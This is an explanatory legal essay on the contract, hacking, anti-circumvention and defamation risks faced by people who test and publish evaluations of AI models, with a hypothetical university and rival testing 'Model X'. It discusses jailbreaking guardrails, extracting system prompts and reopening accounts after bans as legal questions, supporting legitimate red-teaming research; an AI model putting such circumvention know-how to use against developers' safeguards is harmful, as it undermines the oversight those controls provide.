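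A rival might try to use this difference by having an engineer test Model X through a personal account. The engineer could probably publish a review in their own name. But if the company used the numbers in an advertisement, it would be hard to describe the review as the engineer's own.

The Act has other gaps that matter for AI. It does not apply to contracts with employees or independent contractors, so a freelance evaluator hired by the developer can't rely on it. Companies may still forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and may still sue for defamation. The Act covers terms that restrict reviews, but the AI terms that cause testers the most trouble restrict testing itself, and the Act's wording does not settle whether it reaches them. A subscriber could argue that a ban on safety testing restricts performance assessments, since nobody can assess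 a model without using it. The developer would reply that the subscriber can still publish whatever they learned from permitted use.

### EU and UK rules on unfair terms

Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A ban on honest criticism could well fail this test. But the directive covers only people acting outside their trade, business or profession, so a professor testing a model for work doesn't qualify, even with a personal account. In this respect the directive protects fewer testers than the US Act. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar fairness test and covers individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their work.

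Businesses get much less protection. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 covers some standard contracts between businesses, but it mainly governs terms that limit a company's own liability, not terms that restrict what customers may publish. German law protects businesses more, since courts there can review the fairness of standard terms between companies.

A different EU law, the 2009 directive on computer programs, is more useful to competitors. It overrides contract terms that would stop a lawful user of a copy from observing, studying or testing how the program works. In 2012 the EU's highest court applied the same rule, from an earlier version of the directive, in favor of World Programming, which had studied SAS Institute's software to write a competing product. UK copyright law has an equivalent rule. But the rule applies to a user's own copy, so it may help someone who has downloaded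 a model but probably not someone who sends prompts to a company's servers. It also doesn't cover publishing the test results.

### How enforceable are AI terms of use?

Henderson and Lemley argue that many AI terms would fail in US courts regardless of who the customer was. A company can normally control how people use its copyrighted work, but US law does not generally grant copyright to text written by a machine, and many developers assign any rights in the output to the user. The numbers that make up a trained model may not qualify for copyright either. Developers therefore rely on contracts, and federal law limits how far a contract can recreate rights that copyright law withholds.

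This limit is called *copyright preemption*. The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract claims arise under state law. Most courts ask whether the claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. They disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as one. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who agreed to it, and many courts have followed that view.

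The appeals court in New York took the opposite approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics it doesn't own, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. The court rejected the claim because the terms tried to give Genius control over copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Henderson and Lemley think an AI developer is in almost exactly the same position when it tries to stop others from training on output it doesn't own.

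Some judges also ask whether a contract would frustrate the purposes of copyright law, even if the claim has an extra element. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), California federal judge William Alsup rejected X's attempt to use its terms to stop a company from scraping and selling public posts. Alsup objected that X was trying to create its own private copyright system for posts that belonged to its users.

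Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competing models are the terms least likely to survive a legal challenge, because they come closest to controlling copying. These bans also face objections under competition law. A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it agrees to deal on condition that the customer does not compete. Rules against harmful uses are more likely to survive because they concern what people do with a model, not just whether they copy its answers.

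This hurts the university, because the clauses it breaks, on safety testing and bypassing guardrails, are closer to the kind that courts may enforce. The ban on competing models is the weakest clause, but it mainly affects rivals. Preemption would not clearly defeat a ban on publishing benchmark results either, because a 12% failure rate is a fact about Model X, and publishing it copies none of the model's answers. The preemption argument would be stronger if the developer objected to the university posting the transcripts.

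Henderson and Lemley accept that some AI terms may be enforceable against a user who really agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. They reported in 2025 that no developer had yet sued for damages or a court order enforcing such terms. They suggest that one reason is that developers train their own models on material scraped from other people's websites, so a developer that persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly would help those websites sue it.

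### Account closures and the cost of a lawsuit

Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a company that runs its model on its own servers can close a user's account without going to court. The user then has to sue, and may well lose. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by canceling its Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. The court relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services when they make publishing decisions about other people's content. It is uncertain whether an AI developer could use the same defense against a customer who sends prompts, but the developer may not need it if its terms already allow the suspension.

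If the university loses its account, it keeps the results it has already collected but can no longer check them, test the next version of Model X or answer a critic who asks for another run.

Even a hopeless lawsuit can be expensive to defend. CCDH won within a year of being sued by X, but was still in court more than three years after the case was filed. Henderson and Lemley point out that users may give in to avoid a long lawsuit even if they would probably win it. They also report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaking the terms by distilling the companies' models. They don't name the companies or say how many researchers were threatened, so it's unclear how common this is.

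Henderson and Lemley cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts even when the law would not enforce them. A careful researcher who reads a ban on safety testing may therefore drop the project without being threatened, and without asking a lawyer whether the ban is enforceable.

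## Can testing a model break hacking or copyright law?

Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, and a company that sues for damages has to prove a loss. Hacking and copyright statutes can be harsher, with prison sentences for some violations and fixed damages without proof of loss for others. For AI testers, the main question is whether using a valid account in ways the company forbids counts as breaking in.

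### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The broadest provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covers people who obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. An outsider who guesses a password acts without authorization. Exceeding access, which is harder to define, means using permitted access to obtain information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain". For years, prosecutors and companies argued that a website's written rules could determine what users were entitled to. In 2008, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles won misdemeanor convictions against a woman who had helped use a fake MySpace profile against a teenager. The profile broke the site's terms, but the judge later threw out the convictions.

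Under the prosecutors' theory, much academic research was criminal. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites' algorithms discriminated between candidates. They planned to post fictitious jobs and apply for them with fictitious candidates, which the sites' terms forbade. They sued the government, arguing that the First Amendment protected their study. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, decided that breaking the sites' terms would not violate the Act, and dismissed the case without ruling on the First Amendment argument.

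*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) carries more weight because the Supreme Court decided it. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy limited its use to police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Users exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Looking up information they are allowed to see does not count, even if their employer forbids the purpose.

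This reasoning helps rivals as well as academics. Suppose Model X's developer sells API access to Model Y's developer but forbids customers to use it to build a competing product. If Model Y's developer breaks that rule, it has used its access for a forbidden purpose, as Van Buren did, so it may face a contract claim but probably not a hacking charge.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contract terms can count too. Guardrails are hard to classify because they are technical and do block some answers. Still, it seems a stretch to call a prompt that gets around them unauthorized access, since a paying customer is allowed to send text to the model and the model writes its answer for that customer. A tester who obtained other customers' conversations would face much greater legal risk.

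Testing after a ban is also riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms was not enough for liability under the Act. But it found that Power Ventures, which combined people's social media accounts in one place, acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. If Model X's developer closed the university's account and told the laboratory in writing to stay away, a researcher who opened another account to finish the 1,000 prompts could face a similar claim.

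### What the Justice Department's policy leaves open

Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research, or merely because someone broke a website's terms of service, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. The terms-of-service provision applies whatever the purpose of the test, so it should help someone who measures bias through an ordinary account. The policy still allows charges if someone continues after permission has been explicitly withdrawn in writing, and the Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction.

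Because the protection covers only security research, a tester's purpose matters when they get past a real access barrier. They may be protected if they were looking for a security flaw, but may not be if they were measuring racial bias. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, reported after the 2024 copyright ruling that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws.

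The policy instructs federal prosecutors, but the department can withdraw it and defendants cannot enforce it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' hacking laws, or prosecutors in Europe, where protection for security researchers varies by country.

It also does not stop a company from suing. For most civil claims under the Act, a company must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The university damaged nothing, so Model X's developer might have to rely on the cost of the staff time it spent investigating the account. That cost could easily exceed $5,000, but it may not qualify as a loss. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court said that the Act's definition of loss focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files. When X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Judge Breyer dismissed its claim under the Act partly because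 the cost of X's internal investigation was not that kind of loss. Sales lost because of a bad failure rate would be even less like a technological harm. A few developers promise not to sue over approved testing, but such a promise binds only the company that makes it.

### Section 1201 and its exemptions

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, when publishers and film studios feared that perfect digital copies would spread piracy. Section 1201 makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting a file or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure, such as a password, controls access if getting in ordinarily requires information, a process or a treatment that the owner has authorized.

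A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If half of the university's 1,000 prompts used a trick, and a court counted each one as an act, damages would total between $100,000 and $1.25 million. Willful circumvention for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt from the criminal penalties, but Model Y's developer is not.

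The Act has some permanent exemptions, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that section 1201 is preventing lawful uses, or probably will within three years. A temporary exemption lets people circumvent a measure themselves but does not let them supply circumvention tools to others.

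One of these exemptions covers good-faith security research. It applies only to lawfully acquired devices or to computers whose owner or operator has given permission. A laboratory that sends prompts to a company's servers needs the company's permission to qualify.

### The 2024 request for an AI exemption

For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the policy company OpenPolicy and the industry group Hacking Policy Council backed the petition and asked for the exemption to cover research on harmful output generally, including discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Council came to call this "trustworthiness research". A group of academics that included Klyman joined them. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of the research,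 according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register's recommendation.

No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name. ACT, a trade group for app companies, said that the request had no clear limits and could damage every software market. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions, and feared that an exemption for AI would reach those devices too. The objection that mattered most in the end came from a coalition called Joint Creators II, which said that the supporters had not identified any access control they needed to circumvent. The companies' terms of service were stopping them, and the Copyright Office has no power to change those terms.

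The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed with the supporters that the research was valuable and unlikely to infringe copyright. If it did involve copying, she wrote, all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favor the researchers. But she recommended refusal because section 1201 was not what prevented their research.

Perlmutter narrowed the request to models that companies run on their own servers, because the evidence was about those, and then examined the barriers the supporters had described. Login systems are access controls, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But these researchers logged in with valid credentials, and most trial courts have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. Opening a new account after a ban therefore falls outside section 1201, although Perlmutter added that she was not approving of it. Limits on how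 many prompts a customer can send in a given time don't control access in the sense the law requires, because they don't require the customer to supply a password or anything like it.

Guardrails failed the same test because people need no key or authorized process to get an answer from a chatbot, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts will produce one. Perlmutter also doubted that jailbreaking was circumvention. She found no evidence that the system processed a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt, even if it produced a result the developer had tried to prevent. Any penalty came from how the company interpreted its own terms.

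The supporters also had to show that section 1201 was deterring research, and they had little evidence that it was. One team had left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main comparison of models, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated tests. Midjourney repeatedly banned a researcher who was showing that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images, and kept the subscription fees. These cases are good evidence that account closures obstruct research. But neither involved a threat under section 1201, and the record included many studies of hosted models that had gone ahead without apparent trouble.

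Perlmutter was also cautious because an exemption might imply that anyone testing without one was breaking the law, when they probably weren't. She had "significant reservations" about permitting circumvention on other people's servers, where it could invite abuse and add to the cost of running the models.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but supported an exemption. It thought that section 1201 could apply when a researcher used a jailbreak to obtain a model's *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that a developer adds to a conversation. It also gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that they feared the law. It argued that an exemption would still be useful even if terms of service prohibited the research, because breaking a contract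 may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201. If the Register would not recommend a new exemption, the agency wanted her to read the existing one for security research as covering some AI research, reasoning that biased output could be a security flaw. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned for that change and partly because researchers would still have needed the operator's permission.

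The Librarian followed the recommendation, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) took effect on October 28 without an AI exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quoted Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

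### A partial win

Some supporters of the rejected exemption were pleased with the ruling, because if a developer threatened a tester under section 1201 for jailbreaking a chatbot, the tester could now reply that the Copyright Office thought the section probably did not apply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy said AI red-teamers had "cause to celebrate". HackerOne took a similar view in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, though it regretted that the ruling gave researchers less protection than they had asked for. Both organizations had campaigned for the exemption and had some interest in calling the result a success, but the legal reasoning does support them.

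The Register's view is still weaker than an exemption. It does not bind a court, and she repeatedly tied her conclusions to the evidence in front of her. She did not decide whether AI models are copyrightable or whether people who send prompts to a server gain access to the model. Her analysis also does not cover AI software that a device's maker has encrypted on the device. As the Center noted, a researcher who decrypts that software to study bias rather than security probably still risks liability.

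The ruling also does not cover the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Center listed opening a new account after a ban among the techniques that do not violate section 1201, but under *Power Ventures* it may be the clearest way for an otherwise careful tester to violate the hacking statute.

Companies have also tried to apply section 1201 to web scraping. In October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and several scraping firms under section 1201, alleging that they had bypassed barriers protecting Google's search results. Stoltz (2026), in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, warned of the effect of such laws on researchers and journalists who need automated tools to study what people post online. If courts treated measures against automated traffic as access controls, AI testers who use scripts would have less reason to rely on the Register's view of rate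 limits.

### The 2027 cycle

The next round is under way. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the U.S. Copyright Office published a notice sorting requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22.

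Nothing so far suggests that AI research is among the ten. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) names six of them, which concern captioning, disc playback, smart television software, repair and, in two cases, video games. None covers tests of AI models. If the other four don't either, supporters of an AI exemption will have to wait for the following cycle, whose exemptions would begin in October 2030.

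The Register does intend to recommend renewing the security research exemption, for which the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin were among the petitioners. The exemption would keep its current wording, including the condition about lawfully acquired devices or the operator's permission. She also plans to renew the exemptions for *text and data mining*, the computer analysis of large collections of works. Gayed reported that the Office acknowledged in the notice that researchers at nonprofit institutions may use that exemption to break digital locks when compiling AI training data. An academic may therefore have an express exemption for building a training set but only a favorable opinion from the Register for testing the finished model.

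### OpenAI's accusation against *The New York Times*

The best-known accusation of hacking against people testing an AI model came from OpenAI. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and attached examples in which a model reproduced long passages of its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the *Times* had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said getting the passages had taken tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The newspaper replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

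OpenAI accused the *Times* of hacking in a motion to dismiss parts of the newspaper's case. It was not suing the *Times* for hacking, and none of its grounds for dismissal depended on whether hacking had occurred. Part of its complaint was about the quality of the evidence, since results that appear only after thousands of attempts are weak evidence of what ordinary users see. That criticism is fair, but a test is not a crime just because its results are unrepresentative.

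Longpre and colleagues cited the episode as a reason for researchers to worry about section 1201, and supporters of the AI exemption relied on their paper. The U.S. Copyright Office called the allegations vague, found no clear link to section 1201, and gave them little weight. In April 2025 Sidney Stein, the federal judge in New York hearing the case, let the main copyright claims go ahead without deciding whether anyone had hacked ChatGPT. By October 30, 2026, the case had reached summary judgment, when a judge decides which claims need a trial, according to the Association of Research Libraries' newsletter (ARL, 2026). The association had joined a brief on fair use, but a ruling on fair use would not settle whether the newspaper's prompts were lawful.

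## Can a company sue over what was published about its model?

Contract and hacking law mostly concern how testers get their results. A developer that objects to the results themselves can bring three main claims in the US: defamation, product disparagement and false advertising. Each requires a false or misleading statement, so testers who report accurate numbers have a strong defense. They risk liability when they claim more than their numbers support, and that risk is much higher for a rival than for a university.

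### What the company must prove

Defamation law protects the reputations of companies as well as people. The Delaware Superior Court's *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022) sets out the usual elements. The defendant must have published a defamatory statement about the claimant, and a third party must be able to recognize it as defamatory. A public figure must also prove that the statement was false and that the defendant acted with *actual malice*, meaning they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A researcher who makes an honest mistake about such a company is therefore not liable, even if they dislike the company. A leading AI developer would probably count as a public figure, at least in a debate about the safety of its models.

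Product disparagement law protects a product's reputation. New Jersey courts call it trade libel and require the company to prove that the defendant published false allegations about its product with malice and caused it a financial loss, according to *Pacira BioSciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.*, a 2023 decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. Publishing a false failure rate for Model X would disparage the product, while falsely accusing its developer of lying about the rate would defame the company. The two claims overlap, and a developer would probably bring both.

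Small errors rarely make a statement false in law, because courts ask whether its "gist" or "sting" is true. Suppose Model X's developer showed that 15 of the 120 answers the university counted as failures were harmless. The failure rate would fall from 12% to 10.5%, which would hardly change a reader's impression of the model.

A company also usually can't win by complaining that true facts make it look bad. In July 2026 a judge dismissed UnitedHealth's defamation suit over a *Guardian* report on its efforts to limit hospital care for elderly patients. The insurer had complained of a "false impression" but had not alleged that the reported details were false, according to The New York Sun's *Judge Dismisses UnitedHealth's Defamation Lawsuit Against Guardian Report*. X had tried to avoid this problem by suing the Center for Countering Digital Hate for breach of contract rather than defamation.

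A company suing for disparagement must prove a loss, which protects critics much as it does in contract cases. Defamation law can be less demanding, since courts sometimes presume that a serious false accusation caused harm.

### Reviews of speakers and cars

In 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed a loudspeaker, the Bose 901, and wrote that instruments heard through it tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, for product disparagement. After a 19-day trial the judge rejected most of Bose's complaints but found this phrase false, because Arnold Seligson, the engineer who supervised the test, had heard the sound move only along the wall between the speakers. A second judge calculated that Bose had lost 824 sales because of the sentence, at a profit of $129 each, and awarded the company $115,296, including $9,000 it had spent trying to limit the damage.

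Consumers Union won on appeal, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). Seligson had described the sound inaccurately, but Bose had not proved that he knew this when he wrote the review. The Court also told appeals judges to examine the evidence of actual malice independently instead of deferring to the trial judge. A researcher who loses at trial over clumsy wording therefore has a real chance on appeal, though Consumers Union's final victory came fourteen years after publication.

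The Court did not decide whether companies must always prove actual malice in a disparagement case, because Bose had not contested the point on appeal. The Ninth Circuit later declined to settle the question in *Suzuki v. Consumers Union*, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

*Suzuki* is the more worrying case for testers. *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai unacceptable in 1988 because it tipped up during a steering test. The testers had changed the course after the car completed the original one without tipping. The Ninth Circuit let Suzuki's lawsuit go ahead because it thought a jury could infer that the testers had rigged the test. The parties settled in 2004.

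AI red-teamers routinely do something similar, rewriting a prompt until a model fails. This is a legitimate way to find weaknesses, provided the report explains it. If the university had thrown out 5,000 prompts that Model X handled well and presented the remaining 1,000 as an ordinary sample, its 12% figure would be seriously misleading. The developer could also cite the discarded prompts as evidence that the researchers knew the figure was misleading.

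### Scientific disagreements

Courts have given research papers more protection from company lawsuits, even papers that a competitor paid for. The Second Circuit's *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013) involved two companies that sold rival treatments for premature babies' lungs. Chiesi, which made Curosurf, paid another firm to compile a database on the treatments and hired doctors to present the findings. In 2011 the doctors published a peer-reviewed article associating ONY's product, Infasurf, with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death than Curosurf. ONY complained that the doctors had left out data on how long the babies stayed in the hospital, which it said would have shown that the Curosurf babies were healthier to begin with.

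The court, which hears federal appeals from New York, dismissed the case. It accepted that scientific conclusions are in principle true or false, but reasoned that the law should treat them more like opinions because scientists treat them as tentative and test them with more research. This protection covers conclusions on subjects in legitimate scientific dispute, provided the authors did not fake the data and described their data and methods accurately. These authors had also disclosed Chiesi's funding and the study's weaknesses. ONY separately objected to Chiesi's use of the findings in promotional material, but that claim failed because ONY did not allege that the material misstated the article's conclusions.

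The Third Circuit followed this reasoning in *Pacira*. Pacira earned nearly all its revenue from Exparel, a drug for pain after surgery. In February 2021 the journal *Anesthesiology* announced on its cover that the drug was "not superior" to standard local anesthetics. The issue contained a statistical analysis of nine randomized studies, a review of 76 trials and an editorial. Pacira alleged that the researchers had chosen unfavorable studies and combined them badly. The court said that Pacira was disputing the reliability of the methods and had not shown that the conclusion was a false statement of fact. The journal's readers were specialists who had the information they needed to judge the methods.

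This protection has limits. The Third Circuit noted that authors may be liable for conclusions drawn from faked data. It cited a California case brought by the fitness company CrossFit against the National Strength and Conditioning Association, in which the court found that a jury could reasonably conclude the association had fabricated data. Undisclosed conflicts of interest may be evidence of actual malice, though they do not make a conclusion false. A court may also be more willing to treat a scientific statement as verifiable if experts have reached a consensus on it.

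These cases should help the university defend a paper concluding that Model X is less safe than Model Y, because researchers disagree about what counts as a failure and how well tests predict ordinary use. But the count of 120 failures is data, not a conclusion, so the university would need records to support it.

Both decisions concerned peer-reviewed journals, whereas many AI evaluations first appear as preprints or blog posts. *Pacira* still gives such work some help, since the court considered the readers' expertise and the disclosed methods as well as the journal's status. Tushnet (2023) observed in *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims* that courts seem to treat scientific claims as opinion when expert readers get the details, but as fact in ordinary consumer advertising. A technical report that discloses its grading rules and margins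 of error is easier to defend than a chart on social media. A laboratory that withholds dangerous prompts can still describe them by type and let trusted outsiders check the originals.

### *ShotSpotter v. VICE*

ShotSpotter's suit against VICE Media suggests how a court may treat published criticism of an AI product. ShotSpotter sells police a network of microphones and software that detects gunfire, and human reviewers check the alerts. In July 2021 VICE reported that the company's analysts frequently modified alerts at the request of police departments. ShotSpotter sued for defamation that October and asked for just over $300 million.

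The court dismissed the suit in June 2022. VICE had relied heavily on court records, including a ShotSpotter engineer's testimony that staff reclassified sounds at customers' request "all the time". California law protects fair and true reports of court proceedings, and the judge applied that protection to the statements about altered data. He found other statements to be substantially true or opinion. An editor had posted much angrier tweets, accusing the company of "blatant corruption" and of fabricating gunshots. The judge treated those as opinion too, because the editor had linked to the article or attached excerpts from it and the testimony, so readers could assess the evidence for themselves.

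AI testers can also provide links, but they have no court records to rely on. A university reporting its own experiment is not summarizing an official proceeding, so its defense depends on its own logs and methods.

ShotSpotter also failed to show actual malice. The company, by then renamed SoundThinking, later announced that VICE had added a correction to the article. Court documents showed that ShotSpotter's first alert and later report in a murder case had identified the same intersection, so the company had not moved the gunfire's location by a mile. The judge had accepted VICE's account of that case as substantially true. A developer that finds a real error in an evaluation may therefore gain more by asking for a correction than by suing, and spend much less.

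### Why a rival is more exposed

The main additional risk for a rival is the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising or promotion. The claimant must show that the statement would deceive customers about something that matters to their decision, and that it harmed the claimant's sales or reputation, or probably will. The claimant does not have to prove actual malice or even carelessness, so Model Y's developer could be liable for an advertisement it sincerely believed.

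Eastman, which makes a plastic called Tritan, sued a rival Texas company, PlastiPure, and CertiChem, a testing company with the same founder, over their marketing. The two companies wanted to sell plastics that did not release chemicals that mimic estrogen. CertiChem tested more than 500 plastic products and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal without naming Tritan. Before the article appeared, PlastiPure distributed a three-page sales brochure with a chart showing significant estrogenic activity in products made from Tritan. Eastman presented tests from four laboratories that had found no such activity, and the jury sided with Eastman.

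In *Eastman Chemical Company v. PlastiPure, Incorporated* (2014), the defendants argued that their brochure, like Chiesi's article, took one side in a scientific debate. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the comparison because Eastman was suing over claims made to customers without the description of methods and conflicts of interest that a full study provides. The court upheld an order against repeating the claims in marketing but left the defendants free to continue their research and publish the results.

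Numbers that are safe to publish in a paper can thus be unlawful to use in a brochure. The order also bound CertiChem, whose main business was testing, so a paid evaluator that helps a client market the test results may share the client's liability.

### When does a research post become an advertisement?

AI developers often compare models in the same post that launches a new product, so it can be hard to separate research from marketing. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's informational pamphlets as commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. None of these facts alone would necessarily have been enough.

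*Gordon & Breach v. American Institute of Physics*, a New York case from the 1990s, is closer to the invented example. Two nonprofit physics societies published surveys of how much scientific journals cost relative to their length and influence. The surveys rated the societies' journals well and those of Gordon & Breach, a commercial publisher, badly. Judge Leonard Sand decided in 1994 that the articles themselves were not advertising, even though the societies benefited from them. But the societies had also promoted the results to librarians, who buy journals, and he let Gordon & Breach sue over that promotion. After a trial in 1997, he found that the surveys were reliable enough to support the societies' claims.

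On this reasoning, Model Y's developer has a good argument that a full paper on its research site is not an advertisement. The argument is weaker if the paper's main chart appears beside a price list, and very weak if the sales team emails the chart to Model X's customers.

### "Tests prove"

An advertiser that cites tests also claims that the tests support its conclusion, and a competitor can challenge that claim separately. If Model Y's developer advertises that "Model Y is safer", Model X's developer normally has to prove that it isn't. But if the advertisement reads "tests prove Model Y is safer", Model X's developer can win by showing that the tests don't prove it. The Third Circuit explained in a footnote to *Pacira* that such a claim may be literally false if the studies are not reliable enough to support the conclusion with reasonable certainty. The advertiser therefore loses much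 of the protection that the court gave the anesthesiologists, because an unreliable method can be enough for liability.

Courts also distinguish statements that are literally false from those that are only misleading. For a misleading statement, the claimant generally needs evidence, often a survey, of how customers understood it. Nikolaidis warns against reading a false advertising verdict as a scientific review (*Literally False or Merely Misleading*, 2026). A court decides whether the evidence a party chose to present met that party's burden of proof. Model X's developer could therefore win its case without showing that Model X was safe.

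Demonstrations can lead to the same kind of claim. In August 2026 a California federal judge allowed TaylorMade to sue its rival Topgolf Callaway over ultraviolet light demonstrations that allegedly misled customers about golf ball quality, according to Law360's *Callaway Must Face Rival Golf Co.'s False Ad Suit, Judge Says*. An AI company that shows a live audience one carefully chosen jailbreak of a competitor's model takes a similar risk.

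A company that publishes an investigation of a competitor's product cannot count on getting a lawsuit dismissed early just because it calls the document research. In 2025 Adalytics published a report criticizing the performance of a competitor's tools for checking whether people or bots see advertisements. The competitor, DoubleVerify, sued for false advertising, defamation and injurious falsehood, which is another name for disparagement. It alleged that Adalytics presented 115 screenshots as advertisements from DoubleVerify's customers, although at least 62 had no apparent connection to DoubleVerify. Tushnet (2026), in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, describes a 2026 ruling that let most of the case proceed. The court had not decided whether the report was wrong.

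### Has an AI company sued over an evaluation?

As of early December 2026, no developer of a general-purpose AI model is publicly known to have sued over a published evaluation of its model, and no regulator is known to have brought a case against a developer for misstating a rival model's benchmark results. The threats against researchers that Henderson and Lemley reported were about distillation, not false statements.

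In the closest dispute between AI rivals, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued Doximity in June 2025, alleging that Doximity had targeted its source code. By November two rivals were accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported a settlement in October 2026. The case will therefore not produce a ruling on how far AI companies may criticize each other's products.

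AI companies have more often faced claims about their own products. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission said independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. In June 2026 subscribers sued Anthropic, alleging that its "5x" and "20x" plans gave them far less extra usage than the names suggest, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. A federal magistrate judge has since narrowed the case but let it continue, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over what its AI had written about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*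 (2026).

The absence of suits over evaluations does not show that testers are safe. A developer may hold back because it expects to lose, or because a lawsuit would draw attention to the result. It would also have to hand over its internal test results if the case reached the stage where each side must share evidence, which is probably a strong deterrent if those results are worse than the published ones.

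### Three ways to report the invented result

Suppose the university and Model Y's developer each consider three sentences about Model X.

**"Model X failed 120 of our 1,000 prompts."** This sentence reports the result of a particular test, and good records can prove it. The university would face little legal risk. Model Y's developer would also have a good defense, but a true sentence can still mislead in an advertisement. If its engineers had used those prompts to train Model Y, readers would need to know that before comparing Model X's 12% failure rate with Model Y's 3%. They would also need to know which version of Model X the engineers tested, and when.

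**"Model X is four times as unsafe."** 12% is four times 3%, but the sentence turns a result on 1,000 prompts into a claim about safety in general. "Four times" also sounds more exact than the test was. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 95% range for the ratio runs from roughly 2.7 to 5.9.

The mix of prompts is a bigger problem. Suppose half the prompts were direct requests and half used tricks. Each model failed on 20 of the 500 direct requests, while Model X failed on 100 of the trick prompts and Model Y on 10. The totals are still 120 and 30, but "four times" would be wrong for both groups, because the models are equally safe for direct requests and Model X is ten times as likely to fail on tricks.

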